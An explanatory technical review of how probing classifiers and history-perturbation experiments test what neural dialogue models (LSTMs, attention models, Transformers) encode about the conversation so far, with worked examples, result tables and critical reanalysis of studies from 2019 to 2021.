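# Probing classifiers and what neural dialogue models encode about the conversation so far

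## Dialogue models, their internal states and the idea of a probe

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on the frozen internal states of a neural network to test whether they can read some property of the input from those states. In dialogue research, the network is a dialogue model, which has learned to produce the next utterance from the conversation so far. The properties concern the conversation history, meaning all the utterances before the response the model is about to produce. Typical properties are the conversation's length, its topic, the details the user has supplied and the character of the person talking.

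If a probe can identify the price range a hotel guest asked for using only a few hundred numbers from inside the model, then those numbers contain the price range in some form. The model may not use that information when it generates the reply, and much of the later argument about probes is about whether it does.

### How a history becomes a response

The dialogue models in the early probing work have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the history into one or more vectors, each a list of a few hundred numbers. These vectors are the encoder state, and the decoder uses them to generate the response one word at a time. The decoder gets all its information about the history from the encoder state, so that is the natural place to put a probe.

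Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, took a design from machine translation and applied it to conversation. It rests on the LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network processes text word by word and updates a hidden state as it goes:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector for the word at position t, hₜ is the hidden state after that word, and f is a function whose weights are learned in training. An LSTM also keeps a second vector, the cell state, and learned gates control how much old content is kept at each step. For conversations with several turns, Vinyals and Le proposed joining everything said so far into one long input. They called the hidden state at the end of this input a "thought vector". *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) describes an LSTM model that uses this final hidden state as the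 decoder's initial state. The decoder therefore receives a vector of the same size whether the history is five words long or two hundred.

That looks like a bottleneck, and Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, had already treated it as one. They kept the encoder's hidden state for every input word and let the decoder draw on all of them. For each output word i the decoder receives a fresh weighted sum of the encoder's hidden states:

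cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The score eᵢⱼ comes from a small network that compares the decoder's current state with the encoder's state at word j. The second formula turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. This mechanism is called attention. In translation, it helped most with long sentences. The plain model got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words did not. Vinyals and Le saw no significant gain from attention on film subtitles, but their model's input there was only the preceding sentence, so there was little text to compress.

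The hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder (HRED), as described by Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, processes long histories at two levels. One recurrent network compresses each utterance into a vector, and a higher one, the context network, reads those vectors one utterance at a time. The decoder receives the context network's current hidden state. In a conversation of five utterances and sixty words, the context network takes five steps where a flat LSTM takes sixty. Serban and colleagues hoped that the context state would come to represent what the speakers have in common, such as the topic. They also warned that an utterance vector taken from the last word may lose what came at the start of a long utterance. Implementations vary, and Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2021), for example,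 gave their HRED a decoder with attention in *Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information*.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a model for translation that uses no recurrence. Each encoder layer recomputes the vector at every position from a weighted sum over all positions. A weighted sum doesn't depend on word order, so the model first adds a "positional encoding" to each word's vector. The original encoder has six such layers and produces a vector of 512 numbers for each input position. Every decoder layer attends over all of these vectors, so the decoder receives a history of sixty words as roughly sixty vectors.

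This makes architectures harder to compare, because a simple classifier needs an input of fixed size and only the plain LSTM supplies one directly. For the other models, the researcher has to pool the per-word states, or reduce them to one vector, by averaging them or keeping the last. Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) used the final hidden and cell states for the plain recurrent model in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*. For the Transformer, they averaged the states of the earlier utterances, averaged those of the current utterance separately, and joined the two averages end to end. They did the same for the recurrent model with attention, but also included its last cell state. Parthasarathi and colleagues averaged the Transformer's states over the words.

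The probe on a plain LSTM gets the same vector as the decoder, while the probe on a Transformer gets an average that the decoder never receives. In an average over sixty words, each vector has a weight of one sixtieth, so a detail that sits in the vector for a single word, such as "cheap", can easily be lost. A low score for the Transformer may therefore be due more to the averaging than to the encoder.

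### Why the generated text was not enough

Researchers usually compared dialogue models by scoring their output. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the words of a real response, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per word, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely words. BLEU, a machine translation score where higher is better, counts how many short word sequences in the generated response also occur in a human reference response, and penalizes short responses. BLEU-2 uses sequences of up to two words.

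Both reward closeness to one particular reply, although a conversation allows many. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which one speaker suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and asks for something more active. A model's reply that accepts and mentions a film about Turing is sensible, but it gets a BLEU score of 0. When they compared BLEU-2 with human ratings, the rank correlation was 0.36 on Twitter conversations and 0.04 on technical support chats, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Ratings from two random halves of the human judges correlated at about 0.95, so the judges agreed on something that BLEU mostly failed to capture.

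The automatic scores can also conflict with each other. In *DailyDialog*, Li, Su and colleagues (2017) tested several generation models on their new dataset of everyday conversations. With pre-training, the perplexity of an HRED model improved from 59.24 to 37.65, but its BLEU-2 score worsened from 0.174 to 0.026.

Human evaluation also has problems, as Parthasarathi and colleagues tried to show by comparing two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed and had similar BLEU scores. For 2,000 conversation histories, three people each saw both responses and picked the more relevant one or declared a tie. If equal BLEU meant equal quality, ties should have been common, but they made up around 35% of the choices, and in 50,000 random samples of 200 responses they never reached half. The result is a little hard to interpret, because two runs seldom produce the same sentence,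 and a reader will often prefer one of two different sentences even when both encoders hold the same information. It does show that the random seed can sway a typical human evaluation, which uses a few hundred responses.

None of these scores separates the encoder from the decoder. For questions about the conversation history, this seems to me their most serious defect for a researcher who wants to repair a model. Saleh and colleagues quote a system that was asked by a user what it did for a living and replied that it was from South America.

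A poor reply could mean that the encoder lost the question or that the decoder ignored a good encoding of it, and the reply alone doesn't show which. Saleh and colleagues argued that researchers should examine the model's internal states, because reasonable internal behaviour is often a precondition for good output.

### Origins in work on sentence vectors

Probing classifiers were already in use before dialogue researchers adopted them. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used them to examine vectors that represent single sentences. They trained classifiers to predict from the vector how long the sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two given words came first. They assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, then the vector does not encode that property,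 or at least not in a useful way.

Adi and colleagues trained LSTM models to reproduce their input sentence, and varied the size of the vector between encoder and decoder from 100 to 1,000 numbers. BLEU on the reproduced sentences kept rising with size, but the probe's performance on word content peaked at 750 numbers and then dropped. They suggested that a large decoder becomes good enough at guessing plausible text to make up for a less informative encoder. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, output scores like BLEU would hide the encoder's loss of information.

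Other results gave reason for caution about probes. Probes sorted sentences into eight length bins with 82% to 87% accuracy from LSTM vectors with enough dimensions, against 20.1% for always choosing the most common bin. They still reached 45% to 65% from a plain average of word vectors, which was not designed to record length. The numbers in word vectors scatter around zero, so they cancel more as more words are averaged, which makes the resulting vector shorter. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the accuracy. An averaged encoder state could reveal the length of a conversation in the same way.

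Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, extended the approach to ten questions, which they called probing tasks. They credited the general approach to Adi and colleagues and to a 2016 paper by Shi and colleagues. They argued that results from simple questions are harder to misread, that biases are easier to control in simple tasks, and that the method works on any encoder that produces a vector. They also took precautions that later became common. In the task on the tense of the main verb, no target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so the classifier could not just memorise verbs. For comparison, they also tested encoders with random, untrained weights and classifiers given only word counts or sentence length.

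Even so, averaged word vectors did well at predicting the main verb's tense. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to redundancy in ordinary language. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a classifier could get the answer right without identifying the main verb. Conversations are redundant too. For example, someone booking a hotel tends to use the word "hotel".

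### Conversations that come with labels

Probing for a conversation's topic requires conversations labelled by topic. Most of the data for the early dialogue work came from three datasets.

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 10,438 written conversations in which one crowdworker played a tourist and another played a clerk at an information centre. 8,438 are for training, and the rest are split about evenly between validation and testing. The conversations cover seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, taxis, trains, hospitals and police. About two thirds involve more than one. The clerk searched a database by entering the tourist's wishes into a web form, so the form's contents are a running record of what the tourist has asked for.

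The record consists of slots and values. A slot is a type of detail the user can give, such as a hotel's price range, and its value is what the user specifies, such as "cheap". Budzianowski and colleagues count 24 slots and 4,510 values in the training conversations. *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) gives 30 domain-slot pairs for the same dataset, because a hotel's area and a restaurant's area count as separate pairs. Counts of slot labels in the probing literature differ partly for this reason.

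PersonaChat, the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, contains 10,907 conversations, with 162,064 utterances, between pairs of crowdworkers who were told to get to know each other. Each worker played one of 1,155 personas, which are short lists of at least five facts such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children". The collection software rejected messages that copied the persona. A probe for persona therefore has to rely more on paraphrases and hints than on repeated sentences, and some of the facts may never come up in the conversation.

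DailyDialog, from Li and colleagues, has 13,118 conversations from websites for learners of English, with 11,118 for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. The conversations average about eight turns. Each belongs to one of ten topics, but relationships account for 33.33% of them and ordinary life for 28.26%. A probe that always predicted "relationships" would be right about a third of the time, so a topic score that seems good may be little better than guessing the most common topic.

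### A hotel booking, from text to score

In an invented conversation in the style of MultiWOZ, a user asks for a cheap hotel in the north of the city. The clerk offers two and asks about dates. The user wants to arrive on Friday, stay two nights and park a car. The clerk makes the booking, and the user asks for a taxi to the railway station. The model has to respond after each of the user's three turns, so the conversation yields three histories, each with its own labels.

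| History ends with | Utterances so far | Current topic | More than one topic? | Slots filled so far | Values in the latest message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's first message | 1 | hotel | no | hotel price range, hotel area | cheap, north |
| User's second message | 3 | hotel | no | as above, plus hotel day, length of stay, parking | Friday, two nights, yes |
| User's third message | 5 | taxi | yes | as above, plus taxi destination | railway station |

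The researcher first trains the dialogue model in the ordinary way, to produce the next utterance, without using the labels. The researcher then freezes the model's weights and runs the labelled histories through the encoder. For each history, the researcher stores the encoder state, pooled where necessary, with the labels but without the words themselves. The booking is now three vectors, each with a row of labels, and the training part of MultiWOZ, with 113,556 turns, provides about 57,000 such vectors.

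Next comes the classifier. Saleh and colleagues used a small neural network with two layers, while Parthasarathi and colleagues used logistic regression and reported similar results with a small neural network. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether the conversation has had more than one topic, logistic regression computes

p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the stored state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct answers as probable as possible. With the LSTM of Parthasarathi and colleagues, whose hidden state has 256 numbers, the whole probe for this question consists of 257 adjustable numbers. It can only add up evidence along one direction in the space of states, so a high score means that the property is there in a fairly accessible form.

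The current topic has several possible answers, of which exactly one is right. The probe then has a weight list wₖ and a constant bₖ for each topic k, and the probabilities have to add up to 1:

p(y = k | h) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Turn number works the same way once the researcher has sorted it into a few bins. Slots are different because several can be filled at once, as five are after the second message. In such a multi-label task, the probe makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each slot, each with its own copy of the two-answer formula. Values are multi-label too, but there are thousands of candidates, many of them rare, so the probe has few examples for learning the weights for an unusual restaurant name.

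Finally, the researcher scores the probe on conversations that were not used in training. All histories from the same conversation have to be on the same side of the split. In the booking example, the third history contains the first two, so a probe trained on one and tested on another would be tested partly on text from its training data. Parthasarathi and colleagues avoided this by keeping each dataset's original split.

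Parthasarathi and colleagues scored the probes with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the probe predicts), on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that after the second message the probe predicts price range, area, day and internet access. Three of the four predictions are correct, so precision is 75%, and they cover three of the five filled slots, so recall is 60%. The F1 score is 66.7. The reported scores are micro-averaged, meaning that hits and errors are added up over all labels and all histories before F1 is computed, so common slots count for more than rare ones. When each history has exactly one right answer, as with the current topic, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy.

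## First tests of what dialogue models take from the history, 2019 and 2020

One way to test whether a dialogue model uses the conversation history is to damage the history and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, did this to three small models and found that much of the damage hardly worsened their predictions. In 2020, Saleh and colleagues trained probes on the encoder states of similar models and found that the probes usually scored higher when given a plain average of word vectors instead. The numbers from these studies support a more limited conclusion than that dialogue models handled history badly, and some are evidence against that claim.

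### Damaging the history at test time

The method came from work on language models, which predict the next word of a text. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) rearranged the earlier words given to an LSTM language model. They found that word order within a sentence-length stretch mattered a great deal in the most recent 20 words and far less before that.

Sankar and colleagues applied the idea to conversations. They trained each model on intact conversations, damaged the histories only at test time, and measured how much the perplexity of the real response rose. They assumed that if destroying a kind of information barely affects a model, the model makes little use of it.

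They altered the history in ten ways, called perturbations, one at a time. Five act on whole utterances: keeping only the last, shuffling them, reversing their order, dropping the first, or dropping the last. The other five act on the words within every utterance: dropping 30% of the words at random, dropping all verbs, dropping all nouns, shuffling the words, or reversing their order.

The models were an LSTM, an LSTM with attention and a Transformer, each with two layers. The LSTMs had hidden states of 128 numbers, and the Transformer used 300 numbers per word. Sankar and colleagues had tried a Transformer closer in size to the original, but it overfitted on every dataset: it learned the training conversations too closely to do well on new ones. They trained each model five times and reported averages.

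The four datasets were PersonaChat, DailyDialog, MutualFriends and the hardest task in bAbI dialog. In MutualFriends, two people compare the attributes of their friends to find the one they have in common. bAbI dialog is a synthetic collection of restaurant bookings. The table gives the results for PersonaChat and DailyDialog, the two datasets of everyday talk. Its first row shows the original perplexity, and the rows below show the rise under each perturbation.

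| | DailyDialog: LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer | PersonaChat: LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact history | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 | 43.24 | 42.90 | 40.78 |
| Only last utterance kept | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 | +3.27 | +4.44 | +1.90 |
| Utterances shuffled | +3.35 | +2.54 | +0.82 | +6.29 | +6.70 | +1.22 |
| Utterances reversed | +4.04 | +3.31 | +1.25 | +13.11 | +11.61 | +1.41 |
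| First utterance dropped | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.27 | +0.47 | +2.99 | −0.1 |
| Last utterance dropped | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 | +6.10 | +5.58 | +1.59 |
| 30% of words dropped | +1.58 | +2.03 | +1.20 | +1.81 | +2.47 | +0.54 |
| Verbs dropped | +0.87 | +1.37 | +0.63 | +0.68 | +1.11 | +0.40 |
| Nouns dropped | +1.06 | +2.22 | +2.60 | +0.75 | +1.20 | +0.32 |
| Words shuffled | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 | +1.29 | +2.03 | +0.01 |
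| Words reversed | +3.10 | +3.29 | +0.26 | +1.95 | +2.39 | +0.00 |

The most striking result is how little word order affected the Transformer. Shuffling the words of every utterance in DailyDialog raised the LSTM's perplexity by 3.37 and the Transformer's by 0.15. Reversing the order of the utterances in PersonaChat raised the LSTM's perplexity by 13.11 and the Transformer's by 1.41. Across all forty combinations of dataset and perturbation, the LSTM with attention was the most sensitive model 24 times and the Transformer 6 times.

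Sankar and colleagues also print a conversation in which a customer asks a shop assistant for a silk coat. The LSTM with attention produced the reply "How much is it?" both when the history was intact and when the words in every utterance were shuffled.

They concluded that the models do not use much of the information available to them. They also concluded that the Transformer may be learning something like a bag of words, a representation that records which words occur but not their order, and suggested that recurrent models may capture the dynamics of a conversation better than the Transformer.

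The evidence partly fits the idea that the Transformer treats the history as a bag of words. A Transformer gets word order only from its positional encodings, so if it learned not to use them, shuffling the words would have no effect. Dropping the nouns hurt the Transformer on DailyDialog by 2.60 points, so it was using the words themselves. But changing the order of the utterances also affected it, which could not happen with a pure bag of words. The model might be better described as using a bag of words with rough positions, since a word shuffled within its own utterance stays close to where it was.

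MutualFriends provides the clearest evidence that some of these models did use the history. When only the last utterance remained, perplexity rose from 10.60 to 42.73 for the LSTM with attention and from 10.63 to 30.74 for the Transformer. The plain LSTM's perplexity rose only from 14.17 to 15.61, because it had never used much of the information in the earlier utterances. Sankar and colleagues also concluded that attention lets a model use more information from the earlier parts of a conversation.

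### What a small rise in perplexity can mean

The rises are hard to compare because the starting points are so different. On bAbI dialog, shuffling the utterances raised the Transformer's perplexity by 0.38, which looks negligible next to the LSTM's 13.11 on PersonaChat. But the Transformer started from 1.07, so its perplexity rose by 36%, while the LSTM's rose by 30%. Perplexity is an exponential, so the percentage is the fairer measure. By that measure the Transformer was quite sensitive to the order of utterances in a restaurant booking. (The LSTM on the same data was in another class, going from 1.28 to about 45.)

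The Transformer got little from the earlier utterances to begin with. Removing everything except the last utterance worsened its PersonaChat score by 1.90 points. Reversing the utterances worsened it by 1.41 points, about three quarters as much, so most of the small benefit disappeared when the utterances came in the wrong order. The near-zero results for word order are harder to explain by the model's limited use of the history.

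Even there, an unchanged prediction may not mean that the model ignores word order, because it may be possible to infer the original order from the scrambled words. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to put scrambled sentences back in order. It succeeded on 94.8% of sentences such as "Sam throws the rock", where only one arrangement makes sense, and on 50.6% of sentences such as "Sam beats John". They then gave scrambled sentences to RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. Its answers tended to stay the same when the original order was easy to recover, though the strength of this effect depended on the task. In such cases, scrambling has not removed the information that the test assumes it removes.

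Large language models can also repair damaged input internally. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that they recover the meaning of words with scrambled letters progressively from layer to layer. A two-layer Transformer trained on 11,000 conversations probably could not do much of this, but for current models such repair is a serious alternative explanation.

Another possibility is that the response does not depend on the history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations between people and chat models, and judged 36.4% of the later user messages answerable on their own. Models given only the most recent exchange often responded as well as they did with the full history, but their responses were substantially worse with no history. On such data, it may be reasonable for a model to be insensitive to anything before the most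 recent exchange.

A small average effect can also hide conversations in which the history matters, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took 2,973 finished conversations in which users had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced all but the last of the model's replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model produce its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. This is not a general rate, because the conversations were selected for poor results and generating an answer again can change it by chance. In a control with one of the five models, however, replacing replies improved results more than generating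 again alone did.

Perplexity in the 2019 experiments is averaged over every word of every response. In a response such as "I would like to book a table for four", the word "four" may depend entirely on the history, while most of the other words hardly depend on it. Averaging over the whole sentence would make a complete failure on "four" harder to see.

The rise in perplexity after the history is altered can understate or overstate how much a model uses that history. Reversing the order of the utterances destroys no information, since anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it. Yet on PersonaChat it raised the LSTM's perplexity by 13.11 points, while deleting the last utterance raised it by 6.10. On DailyDialog, shuffling the utterances raised it by 3.35 points, and deleting all but the last raised it by 1.70. If the rise measured lost information, reordering utterances could not raise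 perplexity more than deleting them. The LSTM had probably learned to rely on the last utterance it reads, which was usually the wrong one after a shuffle or reversal. If so, its sensitivity mostly reflects unfamiliar input and is weak evidence that it understood conversational dynamics better than the Transformer.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the two effects by training a new model on each kind of damaged text, so that the damage was no longer unfamiliar. They then computed

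share of information removed = (L_damaged − L_intact) / (L_absent − L_intact)

where each L is the average negative log probability per word, from a model trained with that version of the earlier context. A result near 0 means that the damage removed almost nothing usable, and a result near 1 means that it removed nearly everything. On Wikipedia text, deleting every word except the nouns removed only 20% of the usable information for predicting the next 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Applied only at test time, as in the dialogue experiments, the same kind of deletion did much more harm.

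A model's sensitivity to the history may also depend on how it was trained. In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and Cho (2019) added noise to the histories given to larger Transformers, with six encoder layers, and measured the change in perplexity. Some of these models had been pretrained on news articles, either to fill in missing stretches of a sentence or to produce the next sentence. He, Liu and Cho concluded that a model learns to use context during pretraining and then loses part of that ability during standard fine-tuning on conversations.

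*Learning from Perturbations* (2021) still cites the original result as evidence that dialogue models represent the history poorly, and introduces a training method based on perturbed histories to make models use the history more.

### Eight probe tasks and an average of word vectors

Saleh and colleagues wanted to measure the conversational skills that dialogue models encode. They built small and large versions of an LSTM, an LSTM with attention and a Transformer. They trained the small models, which had about 14 million weights, only on DailyDialog. They trained the large ones, which had about 70 million, first on Wikipedia, treating each paragraph as a conversation and each sentence as an utterance, and then on DailyDialog.

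Each two-layer probe received the model's averaged word embeddings, the encoder state, or both. Word embeddings are the fixed vectors that the encoder looks up for each word before it does any processing. Saleh and colleagues averaged them separately for the current utterance and the earlier ones, then joined the two averages.

For comparison, they averaged GloVe vectors in the same way. GloVe word vectors are learned from how often words occur near each other in large text collections. They aren't trained to produce responses, and averaging them discards word order. If a probe does as well with GloVe as with a dialogue model's encoder state, the score isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about conversation. They also reported the majority score, which comes from always giving the most common answer. Both are informal versions of the baselines that later work on chat models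 expects a probe to beat.

The table lists the eight probe tasks with their accuracies in percent. The last two columns are for the small plain LSTM.

| Dataset | What the probe predicts | Training examples | Majority | GloVe | LSTM word embeddings | LSTM encoder state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | type of answer that a question calls for | 5,500 | 18.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| DialogueNLI | whether one utterance agrees with another, contradicts it or neither | 310,000 | 34.5 | 70.8 | 63.7 | 55.4 |
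| MultiWOZ | what an utterance does and in which domain, such as giving details about a hotel | 8,500 | 17.0 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Schema-Guided Dialog | what the user is trying to do over several turns | 16,000 | 6.5 | 71.2 | 63.2 | 47.3 |
| SNIPS | purpose of a single request | 14,000 | 14.3 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 93.4 |
| Winograd NLI | whether an ambiguous pronoun has a given meaning | 600 | 56.3 | 48.2 | 52.2 | 49.4 |
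| ScenarioSA | sentiment of a turn | 1,900 | 37.8 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 62.5 |
| DailyDialog | topic of the conversation | 900 | 34.7 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 56.8 |

No model or input reached the majority score of 56.3% on the Winograd task, so its results don't show how the models or inputs differ.

Averages over all eight tasks show the main finding. The averages given here for the small plain LSTM come from its eight individual scores, because the published averages (65.7, 60.2 and 64.4) do not match those scores.

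| Model | Word embeddings | Encoder state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 70.5 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Small LSTM with attention | 69.7 | 67.8 | 71.1 |
| Small Transformer | 74.7 | 60.7 | 74.3 |
| Large LSTM | 73.8 | 73.6 | 74.7 |
| Large LSTM with attention | 74.0 | 74.0 | 75.9 |
| Large Transformer | 74.3 | 65.0 | 75.7 |

GloVe averaged 74.2 with the small models' vocabulary and 74.5 with the large models', and no encoder state had a higher average. Even with word embeddings and the encoder state combined, the best model beat GloVe by only 1.4 points. Word embeddings scored higher than the encoder state in all three small models and in the large Transformer, and the two scored the same in the large recurrent models. Excluding the Winograd task, word embeddings scored higher in 30 of the remaining 42 pairs.

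Saleh and colleagues concluded that the models fail to encode information about the history that the word embeddings already contain, and that models trained from scratch struggle to learn basic conversational skills. They also offered a milder explanation, that an encoder trained to support responses may emphasise the information needed to produce a response and encode the rest less clearly. For example, people in DailyDialog sometimes answer a question with another question, so the type of answer a question calls for may be less useful for producing a response than for the probing task.

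The way the researchers built the probe inputs explains part of the gap. The Transformer's probe gets an average of encoder states, and this average is not passed to the decoder. The plain LSTM is a cleaner case because its final state goes to the decoder unchanged, yet that state still scored six points below the word embeddings. Almost all of that loss came from tasks that can involve several utterances. The encoder state was 18.4 points behind on MultiWOZ and 15.9 behind on Schema-Guided Dialog, but slightly ahead on the single questions of TREC. The LSTM could be losing earlier utterances when it compresses a conversation into one vector. But the word-embedding input also has the advantage of keeping the current utterance separate from the earlier ones, which the LSTM's final state does not do. For the LSTM with attention, both inputs have this separation, and the gaps on the same two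 tasks were about half as large, at 7.5 and 8.9 points.

The probe itself is another source of error. The word embeddings and the encoder state together contain at least as much information as the word embeddings alone, so a perfect probe would never do worse with both. But on MultiWOZ, adding the small LSTM's encoder state lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 82.4%, because the extra numbers made the answer harder to learn from 8,500 examples. Since accuracy fell even though the input still contained the information, a low score for an encoder state is poor evidence that the information is missing.

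The gap also depends on the particular trained models. *Multi-Source Probing for Open-Domain Conversational Understanding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) repeated seven of the tasks. In a small Transformer trained from scratch, the word embeddings still scored higher than the encoder state on most of them, but never by more than 3.4 points. In a pre-trained dialogue model, the encoder state scored higher on all seven.

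The exception in Saleh and colleagues' results is the task of predicting a DailyDialog conversation's topic. On this task, the encoder state beat the word embeddings in five of the six models, and all six beat GloVe by 3.3 to 8.6 points when the probe had both inputs. Saleh and colleagues gave two possible reasons. First, only this task uses text from the same source as the models' training data, so the results elsewhere may be weak partly because the models don't generalise to new kinds of text. Second, the topic is a label for the whole conversation, and a probe can often predict it without information about how one turn relates to another.

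The topic scores are less certain than the others. The probe's 900 training conversations came from a test set of 1,000, which would leave only about 100 for scoring. With 100 conversations, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about five points. All six models beat GloVe, which is reassuring, but they were presumably scored on the same few conversations.

### Training on shuffled conversations

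Saleh and colleagues damaged the histories during training, whereas Sankar and colleagues had done so only at test time. They shuffled the utterances within each DailyDialog conversation, so that replies no longer followed what they replied to, and trained a second set of models on the shuffled conversations. They then measured perplexity on conversations in the normal order and ran the same probes on the encoder states. If the first set of models had learned something from how people take turns, the second set should have done clearly worse.

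Each cell in the table gives the score after normal training, followed by the score after shuffled training. The average for the small plain LSTM is again recomputed from the individual scores.

| Model | Perplexity | Sentiment | Topic | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 27.2 → 29.0 | 62.5 → 57.0 | 56.8 → 56.8 | 64.4 → 63.6 |
| Small LSTM with attention | 26.0 → 28.8 | 64.7 → 57.9 | 59.0 → 59.3 | 67.8 → 67.9 |
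| Small Transformer | 29.3 → 30.8 | 57.4 → 53.5 | 55.4 → 63.8 | 60.7 → 58.9 |
| Large LSTM | 17.0 → 19.1 | 67.8 → 64.7 | 61.0 → 65.4 | 73.6 → 73.4 |
| Large LSTM with attention | 16.5 → 19.6 | 70.4 → 64.7 | 63.0 → 65.4 | 74.0 → 73.4 |
| Large Transformer | 19.8 → 21.4 | 58.8 → 56.3 | 64.1 → 64.2 | 65.0 → 63.8 |

Training on shuffled rather than ordered conversations never lowered the average probe score by more than two points. Saleh and colleagues concluded that the models learn from shuffled conversations essentially everything they learn from ordered ones, and that they do not use the turn-taking structure of dialogue.

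That goes too far, because the average combines two opposite effects. Sentiment scores fell in all six models, by between 2.5 and 6.8 points. Topic scores did not fall in any model, and rose by 8.4 points in the small Transformer. This makes some sense, because the topic is one of the few things that still connects one utterance with the next in a shuffled conversation, so encoding it is useful. The sentiment of a turn may depend more on what came just before. Shuffled training seems to have changed what the encoders represent, in ways that nearly cancel out when averaged over these eight tasks.

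Perplexity also changed more than the conclusion suggests. Saleh and colleagues describe the average difference as less than 2 points and minor in practice, but the differences in their tables average 2.15. The relative increases range from 5% for the small Transformer to 19% for the large LSTM with attention. In the 2019 experiments, which used different models, shuffling the utterances at test time raised perplexity on the same dataset by 3% to 10%.

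In a parallel case, other researchers had found that RoBERTa models trained on shuffled text did nearly as well as normal ones on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) shows that the shuffled models still contained information about word order, and that they fell behind on other benchmarks where order matters more. Equal scores may therefore mean only that the tasks can be done without order information. Several of the eight probe tasks plainly can be, since averaged GloVe word vectors, which ignore word order, reach 98% on SNIPS and 92% on MultiWOZ.

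### Whether information is present and whether the model uses it

Saleh and colleagues acknowledged that some of their conclusions assume that probe scores reflect how well a model generates responses. A model could have a good encoder but a decoder too weak to use it. But they argued that a model has to capture information before it can use it, and noted that models with lower perplexity tended to have encoder states with higher probe scores. The correlation between perplexity and probe score was about −0.76 among the six small models and the same among the six large ones. For all twelve models together, the published table gives −0.92, but recomputing the correlation from the individual scores gives about −0.80.

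Saleh and colleagues noted that this correlation does not establish a causal relationship. It is also weaker support than it looks, because within each size the Transformers had both the lowest probe scores and the highest or nearly the highest perplexity. The correlation therefore largely reflects one difference between architectures, and averaging the Transformer's encoder states could have produced much of that difference. For the topic task, the correlation within each size was positive, at 0.40 and 0.65, so models that predicted responses less well tended to have better topic scores.

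Whether the encoder state contains a piece of information is a separate question from whether the decoder uses it in the response. In the hotel booking from the previous section, the user's first message asks for something cheap. A probe might recover "cheap" from the encoder state with perfect accuracy even though the decoder offers the most expensive hotel in the city. If the probe failed, the information could be missing from the state, or it could be there in a form the probe had not learned to extract.

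Suppose a researcher deletes "cheap" from the message and the response stays the same. As with a poor reply, the cause could be the encoder or the decoder. The response may also have been "What day would you like to arrive?", which is a good reply whether or not the message mentions price.

A changed response is more informative. The decoder has access to the history only through the encoder state, so if deleting "cheap" changes the response, the state must have contained some information about the word. That information may still not be the kind the test was looking for. When the conversations were reversed, for example, the LSTM's responses probably changed because it had never been trained on input in that order. A direct test of use has to change the information in the encoder state, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the response changes as predicted. Later researchers did this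 with causal interventions.

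## Eighteen questions about the conversation: the probe suite of 2020 and 2021

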